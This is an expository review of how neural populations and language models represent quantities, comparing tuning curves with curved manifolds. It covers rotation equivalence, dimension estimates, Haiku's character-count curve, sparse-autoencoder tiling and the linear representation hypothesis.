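The distances between points do not determine the tuning curves. If N, E, S and W are the rates of the four idealised cells that prefer north, east, south and west, we can replace those cells with four units whose responses are (N − S)/√2, (E − W)/√2, (N + S)/√2 and (E + W)/√2. This rotates state space by 45° in the plane of N and S and 45° in the plane of E and W, so the distances stay the same.

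| Heading | Original rates | Rotated rates |
|---|---|---|
| North | (40, 0, 0, 0) | (28.3, 0, 28.3, 0) |
| North-east | (20, 20, 0, 0) | (14.1, 14.1, 14.1, 14.1) |
| East | (0, 40, 0, 0) | (0, 28.3, 0, 28.3) |
| South | (0, 0, 40, 0) | (−28.3, 0, 28.3, 0) |

The distance between the points for north and east is 56.6 in both versions, and every other distance is unchanged too. But the first new unit's response now rises steadily all the way from south to north, and the third responds equally to north and south and is silent for east and west. An experimenter who recorded the third unit would not call it a head-direction cell. (Firing rates cannot be negative, but adding a constant to each unit's response shifts the whole loop without changing its shape.)

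In general, a rotation multiplies the state by a matrix R whose rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. It preserves distances, so

‖R**f**(x) − R**f**(y)‖ = ‖**f**(x) − **f**(y)‖

while the new tuning curves are mixtures of the old ones:

gᵢ(x) = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ fⱼ(x)

For the ring of Gaussian bumps, one rotation R gives each new unit a pure wave as its tuning curve. The rows of R are the sampled waves cos(kθᵢ) and sin(kθᵢ), scaled to length one, along with a constant row. The unit for three cycles, for example, responds equally to three headings 120° apart. Almost no unit now has a single preferred direction, although the ring has exactly the same shape. PCA performs this same rotation, so the principal components of a population of localised bumps are waves, even though no cell in the population has a wave as its tuning curve.

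Kriegeskorte and Wei show that rotation also preserves the information in the responses if the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction of state space and the same for all stimuli. For noise with a variance of one, the probability of a response **r** to stimulus x is proportional to

exp(−½‖**r** − **f**(x)‖²)

Rotating **r** and **f**(x) together leaves this distance unchanged, so an observer who knows about the rotation will draw the same conclusions about x and make the same errors. The distances do not indicate whether a few selective cells carry the information or many cells each carry a little.

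The shape of a manifold also does not show which stimulus each point represents. Suppose an animal sees some orientations more often than others, and its neurons' tuning curves are squeezed together around the common ones. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that this moves the stimuli along the manifold without changing the manifold itself. Similarly, a ring found without behavioural data does not show which point represents north. To recover tuning curves from a manifold, a researcher needs both the units' axes and the position of each stimulus.

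This equivalence applies to the rotations that Churchland and colleagues found in motor cortex. If x is time, a tuning curve is the rise and fall of one cell's firing rate. Cells with bell-shaped curves that peak one after another, with enough overlap, produce a trajectory that looks like a rotation. Oscillating cells can produce an identical trajectory, because their tuning curves may be a rotated version of the bell-shaped ones. The same data can therefore show both a rotating population state and cells firing in sequence.

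### Speed along the curve

Geometry also determines how well a population distinguishes similar stimuli. Neuroscientists often measure this with Fisher information, written J(x), which indicates how precisely the responses fix the value of x in the neighbourhood of a given stimulus. If the units have independent Gaussian noise with a variance of one, it is the sum of the squared slopes of their tuning curves:

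J(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ′(x)² = ‖d**f**/dx‖²

The right-hand side is the squared speed at which the population state moves along the manifold as x changes at a constant rate. Where the state moves fast, a small change in the stimulus produces a large change in the response. The threshold, or smallest difference an observer can reliably detect, is at least C/√J, where C depends on how one defines "reliably". Integrating the speed √J over all x gives the length of the curve. On the flat circle of cosine-tuned units, the speed is a√(n/2) everywhere, so doubling the number of units raises the speed, and lowers the threshold, by a factor of √2.

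For bell-shaped tuning to one variable, doubling the width of the curves doubles the number of units that respond to a stimulus but divides each squared slope by four, so J falls by half. Narrow tuning is therefore better for fine discrimination, provided the curves still cover the whole range. With two variables, doubling the width quadruples the number of responding units, which cancels the effect of the shallower slopes.

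Fisher information depends only on the manifold's local geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated two units that encoded thirty stimuli, evenly spaced along a curve of fixed length. They started with a straight curve, then bent it and folded it back on itself. The Fisher information at each stimulus stayed the same, but folding brought the responses to very different stimuli close together, so noise could cause an observer to confuse them. As a result, the mutual information, which measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about the stimulus on average, fell. A researcher could detect this change from the distances between all pairs of responses, but not from the Fisher information alone.

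These formulas become more complicated when noise depends on firing rate. If a cell's spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean, and the cell's Fisher information is f′(x)²/f(x). Raising its rate from 10 to 40 spikes per second without changing the slope then cuts the information to a quarter. Shifting the loop this way, which did no harm in the Gaussian case, now makes the code worse. Kriegeskorte and Wei therefore transform the responses to even out the noise before measuring distances, for instance by taking square roots of Poisson counts. They say it is unclear whether a suitable transformation always exists. Noise that arises separately in each cell is thus one reason the cells' own axes can matter.

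### Why linear methods overestimate dimension

The ring example matters in practice because many researchers estimate dimension by counting principal components. In *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, De and Chaudhuri (2023) calculated how large the resulting error can be. They define linear dimension as the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95 per cent. Their main case is a population whose tuning curves have the same shape but different centres. The covariance between two units then depends only on the distance between their centres, so each row of the covariance matrix is a shifted copy of the row above. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are the Fourier transform of one row, which is why waves appear in the ring example.

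For Gaussian tuning to one variable, the linear dimension grows in proportion to 1/s. In the ring example it is roughly 2.8/s, counting the average response as a dimension. De and Chaudhuri expect the overestimate to be modest for head-direction cells, which are fairly broadly tuned and encode a single variable. Many other cells are much more selective. A place cell fires when a rodent is in one part of its surroundings, which can be less than 1 per cent of a large environment.

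The error grows rapidly with more variables, because linear dimension grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension. Each combination of frequencies, one for each variable, needs its own components. Combinations of high frequencies each account for little variance, but there are so many that together they account for most of it. For broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables, explaining 95 per cent of the variance takes more than 600,000 components.

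De and Chaudhuri found the same exponential growth without sparse responses when a unit's response is a product of separate responses to each variable, as when attention multiplies the response to a stimulus. The linear dimensions for the separate variables then roughly multiply, so if each variable alone needed five components, four variables together would need about 5⁴, or 625. Recording more neurons does not correct the overestimate, because the measured linear dimension rises with the number of neurons at first and then levels off at its true value, which can be far above the intrinsic dimension.

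Yet PCA often finds a few dimensions that explain most of the activity. De and Chaudhuri suggest that laboratory tasks may be too simple to reveal more, and that brain areas may use different codes. Motor cortex, for example, may generate movement through dynamics that occupy a fairly flat space. Experimenters can test the first explanation by adding variables to a task. If it is right, linear dimension should rise very quickly.

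A high linear dimension therefore does not show that a population encodes many variables. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, demonstrate this with a network that can be solved exactly. Its units sit on a ring, and the weight from unit j to unit i depends on the angle between them:

Wᵢⱼ = J cos(θᵢ − θⱼ − Δ)

Each unit outputs 1 if its total input is at or above zero and 0 otherwise. With suitable values of the constant J (not Fisher information here) and the shift Δ, the inputs settle into a steady rotation round a flat circle. In tuning terms, each unit's input is a cosine and its output is a box that is on for half the circle. Because the box has sharp edges, it contains waves of every odd frequency, and successive pairs of components have variances in the ratio 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on. In the limit of a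 large network, the outputs do not fit in any finite number of dimensions, although two numbers describe everything the network does. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) used simulations to make the similar point that curvature alone can account for high linear dimension in large recordings.

Analysts might hope to tell the two cases apart by looking at how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next. In several recordings, the variance of the m-th component is roughly proportional to m^(−α). Schmutz and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that

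α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1)

where d is the number of dimensions in the units' inputs and p describes how smoothly each unit converts input to output (0 for an on–off step, 1 for ReLU). An exponent of 2 could then come from two input dimensions and a step, or from four and a ReLU. The exponent alone does not reveal which.

They therefore tried to estimate d directly, recording about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. Their method divides the neurons into two groups and predicts one group's activity from the other's through a small number of latent variables. The predicted activity of each neuron is a simple nonlinear function of a weighted sum of these variables. A few latent variables accounted well for responses to moving gratings and for activity without a stimulus, but not for responses to 1,866 natural images. The high dimension of activity in visual cortex thus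 has different causes in different conditions, and curved manifolds explain only some of it.

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, argues that it is often a mistake to ask for *the* dimension of a neural population. His example is grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. The activity of more than a hundred grid cells mostly occupied about six linear dimensions, but it lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which has an intrinsic dimension of two. Six linear dimensions are expected because a grid cell's triangular firing pattern is roughly a sum of three plane waves at 60° to each other, and each wave takes two dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the useful one for decoding the animal's position, but Perich points out that the shape of the activity in the larger space may matter to brain areas that receive the cells' output.

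### What the equivalence leaves open

Tuning curves and manifolds are the rows and columns of one table, so a recording cannot support one description over the other. Experimenters can still have good reasons to start with one. Single-neuron analysis directly shows how quickly and reliably a cell responds, which is partly why *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of population methods, calls it indispensable. But this choice is a matter of convenience and does not settle whether the brain's connections and readouts depend on particular cells or only on the geometry of the population's activity.

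Kriegeskorte and Wei list four reasons why the particular tuning curves might matter, two of which concern how fast cells can fire and how much energy firing uses. In the four-cell example, shifting the rotated rates to make them positive raises the average total from 40 spikes per second to about 85, and two of the cells must reach 57. Real cells might be unable to fire that fast, and the extra spikes use more energy. The original tuning is therefore better, even though both codes have the same shape.

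A third reason is that a downstream cell may receive input from only part of the population. Suppose such a cell should fire when the animal faces north. With localised bumps, it needs input only from the cells that prefer headings near north. After the Fourier rotation, it would need input from units of many different frequencies, because each unit also responds to other headings. A linear readout that can use every unit with any weights would work equally well in both cases, since it could undo the rotation, so whether geometry is enough depends partly on which cells are connected.

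The remaining reason is that some tuning curves may be easier for a circuit to compute or learn. Kriegeskorte and Wei cite a recurrent artificial network trained to track head direction from turning movements. Its units developed bell-shaped tuning like that of real head-direction cells, although nobody had specified the shape. This suggests that the task and the way the units compute favour such curves, but we can't conclude from a trained network that the same pressures shaped the brain.

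Other researchers look for a simple circuit at the level of the population. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* models the activity **y** of many neurons as **y** = Q**x**, where **x** is the activity of a few hypothetical nodes and the columns of Q are directions at right angles to each other in state space. The nodes are connected to one another and together must perform the animal's task. The varied responses of single neurons are then different mixtures of the nodes' activity. However, the method chooses Q and the connections to fit recorded activity and task outputs, so a good fit does not by itself show that the real neurons are connected that way.

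In the ring network of Schmutz and colleagues, the wiring is known, and it depends on both the population and the individual units. The weight matrix has rank two, so the units influence one another only through two weighted sums of their outputs. Those sums are properties of the population. But each unit also applies an on–off step to its own input, and rotating the inputs before that step would change the outputs, so the units' axes matter as well.

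## Do language models represent quantities by separate features or by curved manifolds?

Researchers can record every unit in a language model, read every connection weight and replace any activation while the model runs, which neuroscientists can't do with a whole brain. Several studies since 2024 have used this access to examine how language models represent quantities such as dates, numbers and positions in a line of text.

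### Forms of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis spread quickly after Elhage and colleagues stated it in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

A single feature that is not a direction would refute the strong form, which covers all features. The survey lists several candidates, including weekdays on a circle, numbers on a spiral and, in an older type of network, positions in a text on concentric shells. The weak form is hard to refute because it covers only some features, so a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of them.

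Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to make the claim about one feature at a time, for a specified model, layer and set of inputs. The result can depend on how one defines the feature. One of their examples is a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to predict the state of the board from the model's activations using linear probes, which are fitted weighted sums of those activations. The probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling white pieces from black, but reached 99 per cent at telling "my" pieces from "yours".

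The survey also separates two questions that researchers often confuse: whether a probe can read a feature from the activations, and whether the rest of the network uses the feature in that form. Answering the second requires an intervention.

Park and colleagues proposed a causal form of the hypothesis, based on pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". In this version, the differences between the words in each pair lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The theory covers only a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

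In a recent survey, Lee and colleagues take the counterexamples to suggest that not all features are linear. In another, Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis that features are linear a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

Even for a single feature, "linear" can mean several things. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish four claims about an activation vector h:

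- **Displacement:** a given change in the feature adds the same vector v wherever it starts, so h₂ − h₁ ≈ v.
- **Decoding:** a weighted sum of the activations, wᵀh + b, recovers the feature.
- **Superposition:** the activation is a sum of feature directions Wᵢ, each multiplied by a strength xᵢ, so h = b + Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ.
- **Subspace:** the feature occupies a flat space of k dimensions, where k can be more than one.

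Days of the week arranged in a circle satisfy the subspace claim with k = 2 but not the displacement claim, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Weekdays were an early test case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed were the first circular representations of concepts that a language model had been shown to use.

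They first had to define when a representation with several dimensions is one feature rather than several simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that either are statistically independent or are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be independent. If each dog breed had its own direction, no two breeds would be active together. A point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), is irreducible. Its coordinates, like those of the compass heading in the first section, are not independent, and both are nonzero at almost every angle.

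Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that any projection places in a narrow band around zero. A feature is more likely to be irreducible if the first score is high and the second is low.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. Two dictionary features could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The dictionary is therefore likely to tile the circle with many directions. With seven evenly spaced directions, neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, which is high for a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and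 plotted the results with PCA. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appeared in order around circles in GPT-2 small, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B.

The intervention test used questions in which counting wraps round, such as which day comes five days after Sunday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues moved the hidden state to another position on the circle, and the model's answer changed as they predicted. The circle therefore passes the test of use as well as the test of readability. (The interpretability company Goodfire found that the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B on such questions also form a rough circle.)

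Seven weekdays are only seven points, however, and a circle also includes the arcs between them. Engels and colleagues report that the representation reflects a continuous notion of time, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether ordinary text ever produces activations on those arcs. The researchers collected 49,678 web passages that end in a weekday. Some of the activations seem to fall between days, but this might be because the preceding text shifts the activations for all seven days together. To test this, the researchers replaced the last word of each passage with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes any shift they share. The paper's title suggests that it favours separate spokes over a ring. A quantity with many more values, such as a character count, is a better test of whether a representation is a curve.

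### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied such a quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. In many texts, every line breaks before it exceeds a fixed width. To predict the next break, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It receives text as tokens, which are not labelled with their length. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks accurately at every width.

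Their main example has lines of up to 50 characters. The current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including a space and the full stop. The word does not fit, and Haiku predicts a newline, the character that ends a line.

The study began with dictionary features from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Ten features tracked the number of characters since the last newline. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two of the features were active at any given count, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells in an animal running along a track.

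The researchers then averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 per cent of their variance. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the result followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The reconstruction blends two or three neighbouring features at a time, which allows ten directions to approximate 150 points on a curve.

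A linear probe also predicted the count, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). This is compatible with a curved manifold, because a curve can bend repeatedly and still always advance in one direction. The probe roughly measures position along that direction, much as altitude shows how far a car has travelled on a winding road that always climbs. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a word fits.

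### Why the curve ripples

Representing the count on a curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between using a straight line and giving every count its own orthogonal direction. The curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable without making any activation vector very long. A straight line would have to be very long to fit 150 distinguishable positions, and the model's normalisation steps, which rescale activations, would squeeze the positions together again. Separate orthogonal directions would use 150 dimensions.

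This compromise has a side effect, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. The Fourier analysis of the head-direction ring in the previous section explains why. Suppose that values are arranged on a circle, and that each should resemble its close neighbours and nothing else. Such a sharp peak is a sum of many waves, but five dimensions have room only for a constant and the first two. With equal weights, the similarity of two values an angle Δ apart is then

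s(Δ) = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5

This is 1 when Δ is zero, falls to −0.25 at about 104° and rises to 0.2 at 180°.

The character-count curve is close to this construction. Fourier waves captured at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, and the gap is partly due to the construction leaving out the widening of later features. Ripples also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. This suggests that packing many ordered values into few dimensions is enough to produce ripples.

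### Finding the end of the line

The activation at each newline represents the width of the line it ends. Haiku compares this width with the current count using attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens. A head turns the current token's activation into a query vector and each earlier token's activation into a key vector. The larger the dot product of the query and a token's key, the more the head copies from that token.

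Gurnee and colleagues describe "boundary heads", attention heads whose weights rotate the character-count curve so that count i lines up with a slightly larger line width, k = i + ε. These heads then attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full.

A one-dimensional code would not allow this. If the query were proportional to i and the key to k, their dot product would be proportional to ik, which keeps rising as the line grows and has no peak near its end. Suppose instead that count i is the point (cos αi, sin αi), with α small enough that the points do not wrap round, and that width k uses the same code. Rotating the query by an angle αε gives the dot product

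cos(α(i + ε − k))

which is largest when k = i + ε. One rotation works for every width, because it moves every count along the circle by the same amount.

A single head does not represent precisely enough how many characters remain. One head, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters. Haiku therefore uses several heads with different offsets. Their outputs add up to a new curve for the number of characters remaining, and two principal components capture 92 per cent of the curve's variance.

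The last step is almost entirely linear. The number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces with little curvature, and a flat boundary separates combinations where the word fits from those where it does not. On real text, this boundary identified where newlines occurred with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Several heads also together build the original curve. Each head in the first layer estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the newline, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the outputs is curved. The five most important heads in that layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

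### Ablation and substitution tests

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers first removed the subspace that contains it from one early layer. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also tried removing a random subspace of the same size.

In the substitution test, they changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example. If μ_c is the average activation for count c, the new activation is

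h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three early layers, for the last two tokens of the text. Even when restricted to the six-dimensional subspace, the change altered whether Haiku predicted a line break. A similar substitution worked for the number of characters remaining.

A third test changed the input text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks a starting point in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" in the "aluminum" example diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character sequences inserted in the same places had moderate effects. The few that caused large disruptions were mostly related to code or were separators of some kind.

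These tests are strong evidence that Haiku uses the subspace. They don't show whether the curve or the ten features are the better description, because moving from count 42 to another point on the curve also turns off one pair of features and turns on another.

### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions. They call this a duality, in which the same representation can be described as a set of discrete features or as one continuous manifold. The computation in each part of the network can also be described in two ways. For example, a boundary head's computation can be described as a long list of interactions between count features and width features, or as a single rotation.

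The researchers prefer the rotation because it is simpler. A feature description may be true, they argue, but it carries a "complexity tax" if it breaks a simple structure into many pieces. However, the geometric description was hard to find without dictionary features. The researchers first tried to do so and made little progress, because they did not know which quantities to look for or at which tokens. They also needed a variable they could measure and vary. For parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they used only features.

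In this study, dictionaries of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line anchors them. A larger dictionary therefore did not cut the curve into ever smaller pieces, which would have made the number of features arbitrary. Some features did split, however. Three were active over the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but two of them depended on the width of the line or the distance to its end.

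*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found related but less uniform structure in open models. In three models, one principal component held more than 90 per cent of the variance for bracket nesting depth and for table column. Number size needed four or five components, and a plot of them showed no clear order. In Gemma 2 2B, some dictionary features peaked at particular bracket depths, as in a tiling. But depth zero was far from the other depths, which were nearly identical, and one distant point can produce most of the variance. A probe for bracket depth also did not generalise reliably beyond its training data. These results are therefore weaker evidence for a counting curve than the 150 ordered averages in Haiku.

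### Capture, shattering and dilution

The ten features in Haiku tile their curve neatly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined whether sparse autoencoders usually do this. They start from a generalised form of superposition, in which an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ maps it into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the usual sum of feature directions.

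A manifold with an embedding dimension of k can appear in a dictionary in three main ways:

- **Capture:** a fixed group of at most k dictionary features rebuilds every point on the manifold.
- **Shattering:** different features cover different stretches, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features are active at each point, and no group of k features is enough.

Bhalla and colleagues treat shattering and dilution as two forms of tiling. For example, if the weekdays form a circle in a plane, shifted so that both coordinates are always positive, two features would capture the circle, one for each coordinate. Seven features, one for each day, would shatter it, and twenty features with broad, overlapping ranges would dilute it. By these definitions, the features in Haiku tile their curve rather than capture it, because only two or three of the ten are active at once.

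The researchers proved that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold if some k features in the dictionary span its subspace, the reconstruction error is low and every pair of features has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a curve that spans six dimensions, the limit is 1/11, so the dictionary's directions must be almost orthogonal. There is little reason to expect trained autoencoders to meet these conditions.

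The first test of the idea used artificial data in 128 dimensions, which mixed 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and doughnut-shaped surfaces. The autoencoders had 512 features and captured the manifolds best when about four were active at a time. Fewer active features led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on the layer 19 activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The types were the standard version with a sparsity penalty, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which differ mainly in how they choose which features stay active or how they organise the dictionary. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with between 64 and 256 features active at a time. They analysed only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

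The known manifolds came from sentence templates in which one thing varied, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a year. For each manifold, the researchers added the most useful dictionary features one at a time and measured how well the chosen features together reconstructed it. The fit kept improving well beyond the manifold's embedding dimension before it levelled off. The average result across manifolds and autoencoders was dilution.

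The tuning curves along the years manifold show that most autoencoders learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit, with the last-digit features becoming active every ten years. A feature that responds to 1914, 1924 and 1934 covers several separate parts of the curve, so it is more like a grid cell than a place cell. This may be why the years look messier than the character count, since a written year has repeating digits and a position in a line does not.

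Each weekday had its own most active feature, but the boundaries between the features' regions depended on the type of autoencoder, so the tiling is partly a product of the autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the many possible tilings may also explain why two training runs often produce different features.

### Grouping features by Ising couplings

If many features share a manifold, researchers need a way to find out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their directions, but features that cover separate stretches of a strongly curved manifold can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted

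p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relation between features i and j after accounting for the other features. Captured manifolds should give positive couplings, because their features are active together. Shattered ones should give negative couplings, because an active "Monday" feature makes an active "Tuesday" feature unlikely. Diluted ones should give a mixture. Features with strong couplings of either sign may therefore belong to the same manifold.

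The researchers compared this method with four others on the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the three groups best, while cosine similarity failed. The test was small, using only the top three features for each manifold. The Ising method also recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary, and it found a manifold that nobody had looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues nonetheless call such grouping a workaround, because many features have mixed selectivity and blur the groups. They would prefer tools that look for manifolds from the start.

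### What the linear side can reply

Defenders of the linear hypothesis can accept most of these findings, because a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and dispute only that all features are one-dimensional. But any finite set of activations lies in some linear subspace, so this defense is informative only if the subspace has few dimensions, as it does for the character count.

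A manifold can also combine linearly with other features. The model can add the contributions of different manifolds, and it can scale a point on a manifold to make the feature stronger or weaker. In footnotes, Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature manifold as including all scaled copies of itself, down to the origin. Bhalla and colleagues also keep the additive structure in their sum of manifolds. But both groups reject the assumption that each term in the sum must be one-dimensional.

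A bolder reply is that one-dimensional features produce the manifold together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reconstructs manifolds from the activations of dictionary features alone, ignoring the features' directions. Its examples include twelve features related to months. Because neighbouring features tend to be active together, the list of their activations has the geometry of the manifold. This is the relation between tuning curves and a neural manifold described in the previous section. It shows that separate features and curved manifolds are compatible, but not that the model computes with the features. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, any autoencoder that reconstructs the model's activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it divides them up awkwardly.

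The most direct support for the linear side comes from *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the larger number in each. The numbers lay on a curved manifold in the model's activations. The researchers then copied parts of the activations from one prompt into another to see which parts changed the answer.

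They found that single directions were enough to do so. The model represents each number along its own direction, and an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two add:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly orthogonal directions, and f₁ and f₂ let the spacing along each direction be uneven. Moving the state within the plane of v₁ and v₂ changed the answer predictably. Single units in the next layer compare the numbers over limited ranges, and units in the layer after that combine these local comparisons into an answer. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparing numbers and acknowledge that tasks such as addition may use more of the curve.

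Using the four claims that Yao and colleagues distinguish, the findings compare as follows:

| Claim | Weekday circle | Character count in Haiku | Numbers compared by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Fails, since each step has a different direction | Fails, since the curve keeps turning | Holds for direction, but the size of a step may vary |
| Decoding | Needs two weighted sums, for sine and cosine | Holds, with an R² of 0.985 | Holds, possibly on an uneven scale |
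| Superposition | Possible with one two-dimensional term or many tiled features | Possible with one curved term or about ten tiled features | Holds, since the two numbers' vectors add |
| Subspace | Two dimensions | About six dimensions | One dimension per number |

The weekday and character-count findings are therefore good evidence against the idea that each quantity has one direction and that equal changes always add the same vector, but not against superposition. The comparison study also shows that a curved representation need not lead to a curved computation. Haiku rotates its counting curve, while Qwen appears to use only one direction for each number.

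Yao and colleagues also ask which findings would survive a harmless change of coordinates. Linear decoding survives any invertible linear change of the activations, because the probe's weights can change to compensate. The figure of six dimensions for 95 per cent of the variance does not, since stretching one axis alters the variance along it. The picture of a boundary head rotating one curve onto another is open to a similar doubt. In ordinary attention, multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by its inverse transpose changes the shapes of both curves inside the head but leaves every dot product the same:

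(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk

The rotation thus depends partly on how one draws the curves, but the peak in the dot product just before the end of the line does not.

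## When is a manifold produced by the task or the analysis?

A recording can show a low-dimensional shape even when the mechanism behind it is not low-dimensional. The experimenter may have varied only one or two things, or the analysis may have turned smooth signals into arcs and loops. With language models, the training text may also already contain the shape.

### Simple tasks

Suppose a monkey reaches in eight directions and a researcher averages each neuron's activity for each direction. This gives eight points in state space. Once the researcher subtracts their average, the eight points span at most seven dimensions, whether the recording covers 100 neurons or 100,000. Following the activity through time adds more points, but firing rates change gradually, so neighbouring moments add little new information.

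Gao and Ganguli turned this argument into an upper bound on dimension. The bound rises with the range each task variable covers and falls with the smoothness of the activity, meaning how far a variable must change before the population state changes substantially.

We can work out an example with a measure of dimension called the participation ratio, which needs no cut-off such as 95 per cent of the variance:

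D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. If k components share the variance equally and the rest have none, D equals k. Now suppose that a recording lasts for a time T, and that the average similarity between population states a delay Δ apart is exp(−Δ²/2τ²). (Similarity here is the dot product of two states, divided by the states' average squared length.) If T is much longer than τ, D can be at most about

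T/(τ√π)

counting the average state as one dimension. For a recording of one second and a τ of 100 milliseconds, this is 5.6. If similarity falls off in the same way with the direction of the reach, with a width of one radian, the full circle of directions contributes another factor of 2π/√π, or 3.5. The limit for the whole experiment is then about 20.

A measured dimension close to 20 would reveal little about the circuit, because we would expect it from any varied population whose activity is this smooth. A dimension well below 20 would suggest that something in the circuit restricts the activity further. Adding variables to the task raises the limit, but recording more neurons doesn't. Perich notes that activity in motor cortex appears to have more dimensions when researchers sample a broad set of movements than it had in the reaching experiments of the 2000s.

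### Smooth signals

PCA can find orderly patterns even when units have nothing in common. If the activity of 1,000 units follows independent random walks over time, and each unit's average is subtracted, PCA returns cosine waves. The first component traces half a cycle over the recording, the second a full cycle, the third one and a half, and so on. The variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k², so the first two hold 61 and 15 per cent. Since cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. An analyst would see a clean arc that accounts for three quarters of the variance, although no two units share a signal.

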